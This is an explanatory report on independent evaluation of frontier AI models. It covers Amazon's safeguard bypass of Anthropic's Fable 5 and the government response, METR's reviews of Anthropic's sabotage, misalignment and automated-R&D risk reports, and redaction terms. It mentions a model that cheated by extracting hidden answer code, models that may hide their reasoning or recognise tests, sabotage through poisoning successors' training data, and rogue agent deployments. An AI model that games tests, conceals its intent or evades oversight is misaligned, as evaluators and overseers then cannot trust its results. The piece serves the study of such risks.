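Neither side denied that Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify software flaws. But Anthropic told officials that this did not show a flaw in the model's safety systems, and its statement called the results disclosed to it harmless or minor. The central question was how much more the technique let an attacker do than the models anyone could already use.

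Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 addresses that question directly and has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask. But Anthropic had given her the report, so her review was not neutral. The comparison also covers only the flaws in the demonstration. Finding easy flaws doesn't show whether a bypass exposes little or everything, because weaker models find them too.

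The officials held that Mythos-level ability was itself the danger. One told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. If so, the right comparison was with what the technique might make possible on harder targets, but the officials did not publicly show that it made anything possible there.

A test could have shown which side was right, since Anthropic had both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and a government laboratory could have supplied the tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mythos 5 without safeguards solves 40 of 50 hard hacking tasks and GPT-5.5 solves 15. If Fable 5 with the bypass solves 16, the bypass exposed almost nothing new. If it solves 38, the safeguards failed and Anthropic's comparison was misleading.

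| Step | What happened in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Private query | Amazon told Anthropic, and Anthropic judged the finding minor |
| Joint rerun | None reported before the order, and technical meetings only afterward |
| Third-body retest | The NSA reportedly reviewed Amazon's findings, but no account describes a neutral retest |
| Notice to leadership | Bessent and other officials spoke to Amodei directly on Friday |
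| Notice to a regulator | Jassy told the Treasury secretary, who does not run export controls |
| Restriction | The Commerce Department acted about a day after Jassy's call |

The two skipped steps were the ones that could have settled the facts. The officials had reason to act quickly, since a hacker could have used the same technique before a test was done. But that risk justifies only a short pause while the two sides run the comparison, and the government had no tool designed for such a pause. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems and was on "very shaky legal ground".

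It was also unclear who was in charge. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a clash between Bessent and Cairncross while Cairncross was holding his own technical meetings. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government. Amazon's case suggests a similar problem for outside testers, as one of its engineers said colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched".

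### The return of the models and the promised standards

Anthropic's technical staff, including Carlini, went to Washington that weekend. The talks had stalled by Tuesday, June 16. Two days later Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that included a joint framework for judging when a future jailbreak is seriously dangerous.

On June 26, Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", writing that the talks had yielded "significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). On June 30, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public on July 1. By then, Anthropic had added safeguards against the technique Amazon had found, and these sent more cybersecurity requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

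The repair had drawbacks beyond the lower score that Mercor measured. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that users complained about blocked questions in basic biology and tighter limits on coding. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding tasks would go to Opus 4.8 and promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate work.

Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, which Reuters saw, listed conditions that Anthropic had accepted. According to DW, they included proactively detecting and addressing security risks. Anthropic also committed to work with the government to develop protocols and standards for assessing the security of AI models. That commitment left open how much extra ability a jailbreak has to expose before the government steps in.

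Lifting the export restrictions did not settle the original dispute either. In his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick credited the department's Bureau of Industry and Security with evaluating the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Diversion means a product reaching people who shouldn't have it. A finding that the repaired model posed an acceptable risk is little evidence of how dangerous the bypass had been.

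CAISI seems the obvious body to have run the missing comparison, since it belongs to the department that issued the order and already had an agreement with Anthropic. But neither Herrera and Nolan's reconstruction nor Axios' accounts of that week mention CAISI. Anthropic's statement lists UK AISI among the bodies that tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and for the American side it lists only "the US government". If CAISI examined Amazon's technique, it did so privately, in the same month that officials reportedly told it to pause its public reports.

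### The EU AI Office's powers

The European Union's AI Act puts several of these steps into law. It gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, powers over general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT. The Commission could use these powers from August 2, 2026, under the Act's timetable.

The Office can request a developer's documents and test results. If those are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act, the Office can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, which broadly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It may appoint independent experts for the evaluation and demand access through the model's programming interface or by deeper means, including the source code.

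An outside evaluator can't start this process itself, but the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can send the Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. Companies that build products on a model can also file a complaint about its developer. Amazon's researchers could have filed such a complaint instead of contacting a cabinet member.

If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce it. It can also ask a developer to comply with the Act's ordinary duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Office may first open a structured dialogue, and if the developer offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding. A developer that ignores a requested measure or refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15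 million, whichever is higher.

The developer also has procedural rights that Anthropic lacked in June. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond, though it can move faster in an emergency. But the Act does not specify how large a gap between the Office's result and the developer's is acceptable, how many reruns to do, or whose figure stands.

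## Publishing a result that qualifies a developer's claim

Few disagreements reach a regulator. More often the evaluator can only publish its findings, and it usually accepts part of the developer's claim and disputes the rest. It has to decide when to publish, who sees the draft, what to leave out and how to show corrections. METR has described how it made these choices in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

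### October 2025: agreement with graded objections

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. Its case relied on the claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

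METR assessed each claim separately for the information behind it, the rigor of the reasoning and whether METR agreed. It also graded its objections as minor (very unlikely to change the main conclusion), significant (casting real doubt on one claim without overturning the conclusion) or critical (probably affecting the conclusion). The published review has nine minor issues, three significant ones and no critical ones.

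METR's main objection was that training could have taught Opus 4 to act on bad motives without writing them down, in which case reading its reasoning would reveal little. METR therefore only "mostly" agreed that the model couldn't hide its reasoning. METR still agreed that the overall risk was low, largely because Opus 4 wasn't capable enough to do much damage.

Much of the useful work came before publication. Anthropic sent METR a draft on August 20, and METR replied with a checklist of assumptions for the company to confirm. Anthropic at first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down without giving them up. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised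 parts of its report. METR couldn't publish the answers to the checklist, so it published the questions. METR also interviewed an Anthropic employee who had not seen the answers, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview is a weak check.

The exchange improved Anthropic's report but also hid some of its original faults. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones, nearly twice the final total. METR gives those counts only in a footnote, so readers mostly see Anthropic's argument after METR had helped fix it.

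### March and May 2026: two versions, two reviews

In 2026, Anthropic gave METR a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11, and a revised version, dated March 3. METR published reviews of both and told readers to rely on its review of the February version, because that was the report as METR first received it.

METR again agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it considered several of the supporting claims weak. It was most doubtful about the alignment assessment, Anthropic's tests for signs that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Opus 4.6 may have recognized that it was being tested, and METR knew of some minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

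The review in May was more critical. Anthropic had concluded in its February 2026 Risk Report that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model automating research and development in any field. METR wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Part of the evidence was an internal survey about use of the model, and METR objected to its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic's argument ignored the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it fully.

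The miscounted answer is the easiest of these faults to prove but probably not the most important. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 employees received a question, 19 answered no and one left it blank. If Anthropic reported 20 noes, the share of staff who would say yes could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 19 noes, it could be as high as 15%. Correcting the count matters much less than the small sample, which cannot rule out that one employee in seven would say yes.

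METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, namely METR's own evaluations and the lack of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating a key field. It was right to state the two judgments separately. Readers who heard only that METR agreed might trust Anthropic's survey when the company uses it to clear a stronger model, while those who heard only that the report was inadequate might think Opus 4.6 was dangerous.

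METR again published an original and an updated review and pointed readers to the original. In the updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Keeping both versions lets readers see how good the developer's argument was before anyone corrected it. It also gives a developer less reason to submit a careless draft and let the reviewer fix it. OpenAI kept no such public record when it changed the figures in its GPT-6 Astra launch post.

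### October 2026: the same conclusion for a different reason

Anthropic's next Risk Report, published on August 14, 2026, covered the period up to July 15. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

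METR replied with Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The reason for the low risk matters because limited capability provides less protection with each new model.

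METR read an internal version of Anthropic's report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could not show readers the examples, but it could tell them which way the examples had changed its opinion. That is more useful than only noting that some material is confidential.

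Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions. METR's changes during Anthropic's review of the draft were limited to wording, clarifications and some details of method, and left the conclusions unchanged.

A review of one section also doesn't show whether the rest of a report is sound. The Next Web's reporter thought the most serious disclosure in the August report was in the section on chemical and biological weapons, about contractor chats for which Anthropic's blocking filters had not been running. A reviewer should therefore name the sections it did not examine, because readers may otherwise assume it approved of them.

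### November 2026: conclusions without most of the evidence

On November 5, METR published two more documents after getting much deeper access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

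The companion document is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. Outsiders therefore can't check METR's interpretation of evidence on which competent readers might disagree.

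*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic published with what METR could read. Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded two. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

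Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate but left out the uncertainty. The evidence was too ambiguous to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so "not yet" gave readers a firmer answer than Anthropic had.

### Vetoes, redactions and silent withdrawal

METR did its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under nondisclosure agreements, and it had neither the right nor the responsibility to report its findings outside the companies. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it asked people not to describe that work as audits.

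By June 2026, METR could publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose cheating had left it without a reliable time horizon, but only with approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would check for confidential information and would not extend to conclusions about risk. METR says it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result, and it was free to publish anything that depended only on public information. However, OpenAI could legally block conclusions that depended on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

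That warning is justified even if OpenAI behaved perfectly. Readers see only the posts that a company approved and would probably never learn of one it blocked, so a record of approvals without changes is weak evidence of how the company would treat a damaging finding.

METR had better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to a wide range of private information and to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but could not make them highly robust.

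METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its private information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

Two other terms limited what readers could learn. A company could leave the project silently and for any reason until it had approved the use of its private information. Companies could also redact or anonymize private information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that this judgment was subjective and that companies removed some interesting supporting details without a note in the text.

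Letting companies withdraw silently is the more serious problem, because the report covers only the four that stayed. Readers can't know whether a fifth company left, or whether it left after seeing an unfavorable private report. METR could fix this by announcing the participants at the start, although some companies might then refuse to join.

| Publication | What the company could do | What happened |
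|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, October 2025 | Review the text under a nondisclosure agreement | Anthropic changed nothing, but its checklist answers stayed private |
| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Redact its own private information or leave silently | Companies removed some supporting details |
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June 2026 | Withhold approval of the post | METR changed no conclusions |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part | Anthropic redacted nothing |
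| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Redact private information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had more power over the misalignment review than over the acceleration assessment but removed much less from it, probably because the review contained little sensitive information. METR had seen only the internal risk report for the review, but it had seen extensive private data for the acceleration assessment. Deeper access makes an evaluator's conclusions more reliable but leaves it with more evidence that it cannot publish.

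Anthropic changed its terms in October 2026. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish the results of its assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six METR evaluators are taking part and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

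Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. According to its own profile page, METR is funded by donations, has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose conflicts that it can't remove. But AI companies give it free access to models and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. METR could survive without any one company's money, but it needs the companies' cooperation to do this kind of work.

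### The price of voluntary access

METR admits that this dependence affected the Frontier Risk Report. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because it wasn't solidly defensible or particularly relevant. A reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

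Leaving out a shaky claim that has little to do with the main question does no harm. Avoiding comparisons is more harmful, because a buyer or regulator may most want to know which company controls its agents worst. Evaluators make these choices before any company uses a veto, so a statement that the company requested no changes doesn't reveal them.

An evaluator that publishes harsh findings could lose its access, and the public would then learn less about the next model. But Anthropic's behavior gives some reason to doubt that this usually happens. METR called Anthropic's automated R&D case inadequate in May, but Anthropic gave METR much deeper access in October. Anthropic was under other pressure by then, because it had publicly committed to stronger outside assessment and signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators.

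The evaluator can reduce the risk by negotiating over details but not conclusions. Before it sees anything confidential, it should get written permission to publish its overall judgment, to say that the company made redactions, and to say whether its findings depend on the redacted material. METR had the last two rights for its November reviews.

### What to withhold

In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in Anthropic's sabotage report and to judge them on four points. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons justified the removals, whether the result balanced the company's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's substantive disagreements. An evaluator can apply the same tests to its own draft.

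METR found those redactions small and reasonable. Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, so readers could tell the rest of the text was intact. But METR asked for a summary of one of them, Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4 wasn't dramatically more capable than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. In the final version, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, a measure of computing power that also accounts for better training methods, but it kept the figure private. METR said it could not directly verify the estimate.

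*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Public evidence lets companies learn from each other's practices and lets scientists outside the industry join the discussion about standards. Readers can also judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra accepts that confidentiality and limited staff make full transparency impossible. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. METR described its methods in that investigation but did not share its prompts or code.

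Cotra also thinks companies' safety claims are still too imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. "Very low" risk has no number attached, so METR and Anthropic could agree on the phrase but have different probabilities in mind. The evaluator can help by restating the claim in testable terms before giving its verdict.

An exact description of a way around a model's safeguards would help attackers, but an evaluator can usually report how much the method achieves without explaining how it works. In the dispute over Claude Fable 5, for example, a test score obtained with Amazon's bypass would have informed the public without revealing the bypass. If even the score would tell attackers which model to target, the evaluator can hold it back until the developer has fixed the problem, and should set a date for publishing it.

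Test questions are a different kind of secret, because publishing them mainly harms later evaluations. A full transcript of a run often reveals the task and its answer. METR's post on Sol avoids this by leaving out which task was involved, while still describing how the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR also ended its 2025 review with a canary string, a unique run of characters that developers can use to keep a document out of their training data, though only if they search for it.

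Publishing a random sample of transcripts and then retiring those tasks would let readers check some of the evidence. A suite of 100 short tasks would still be usable after losing ten, but METR's time-horizon suite might not be, because a few long tasks determine its estimate for the strongest models.

Confidentiality also limits checking inside the evaluator's organization. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they discuss it by codename. This protects the developer's secrets but leaves fewer colleagues to notice a mistake. In the 2025 review, METR started with a small team and later got permission to share the material with the rest of its core staff.

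### When to publish, and who sees the draft

All of these risk-report reviews covered models already in use. METR published its October and November 2026 reviews 67 and 83 days after Anthropic's August report, and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 in the meantime. Waiting can improve a review, as it did in March and May, when METR relied partly on what had happened since the release of Opus 4.6. But a review published after a model's release can't affect the decision to release it, and readers may wrongly apply the review to a newer model. METR reduces that risk by stating the date its conclusion applies to.

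An evaluator that disagrees with a launch claim could publish a short notice as soon as it finishes its control run, and a full analysis later. If the claim concerns a dangerous ability, the evaluator can delay the public notice until the developer and the relevant authority know about the result.

The developer should see the draft before publication, because it may spot a wrong setting or a passage that reveals a secret. A week for review, as in the Frontier Risk Report, is enough for a short notice. The evaluator should ask only for factual corrections and confidentiality concerns, and should record what changed. If the developer disagrees with the conclusion, it can write a reply to be published with the notice.

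### A worked notice

The invented model M solved 60 of 100 programming tasks with ten million tokens per task and 48 with one million. Suppose its developer also told customers to expect the higher score from its standard product, which stops at one million tokens. A government institute runs M once with each budget and publishes this notice.

| Part of the notice | Entry for M |
|---|---|
| Finding | We came close to the developer's score with its own budget. We do not support its statement about customers, because M solved 48 of 100 tasks with the standard product's budget. |
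| The claim | The developer's exact words, with the date and an archived copy of the launch post |
| Setup | M's version identifier, the developer's harness, high reasoning effort, one attempt per task, a code interpreter, no web search, safeguards on |
| Results | Developer, ten million tokens: 60. Institute, ten million: 58. Institute, one million: 48. |
| Chance | The developer's run and our run with ten million tokens disagreed on six tasks, four of them in the developer's favor. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 69% of the time. Our two runs disagreed on 12 tasks, and the larger budget did better on 11. Chance would do that about 0.6% of the time. |
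| Cheating and refusals | M cheated on one task in the run with one million tokens. We counted it as a failure, and counting it as a success would give 49. M refused no tasks. |
| Evidence from the developer | Its harness code and its results for each task |
| Withheld | The harness code, at the developer's request, and the task texts, to keep them out of training data. Our finding on the developer's score depends on that code. Our finding on the standard budget does not, because a run in the public product also gave 48. |
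| Review of the draft | The developer had seven days to correct facts and identify secrets. It corrected the name of one tool. It had no right of approval. |
| Ties | The developer gave us free access to M. We received no payment. |
| Developer's reply | Printed in full, or "none received by the deadline" |
| Versions | First published March 10. Corrected March 24, when we fixed a cost figure. Both versions remain online. |

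The finding comes first because many people will read nothing else. It covers the score and the statement about customers separately. If the institute wrote only "we measured 48, not 60", it would suggest that the developer had invented its score. If it wrote only that it had reproduced the score, customers would still expect 60.

For a dangerous ability, the institute would leave the transcripts out of the notice and name the authority that holds them. It would also report a score that counts refusals as successes, and state whether the result crosses the developer's own threshold for extra safeguards. If it can't publish the evidence for that judgment, it should at least disclose whether the withheld evidence made the model look more or less dangerous.
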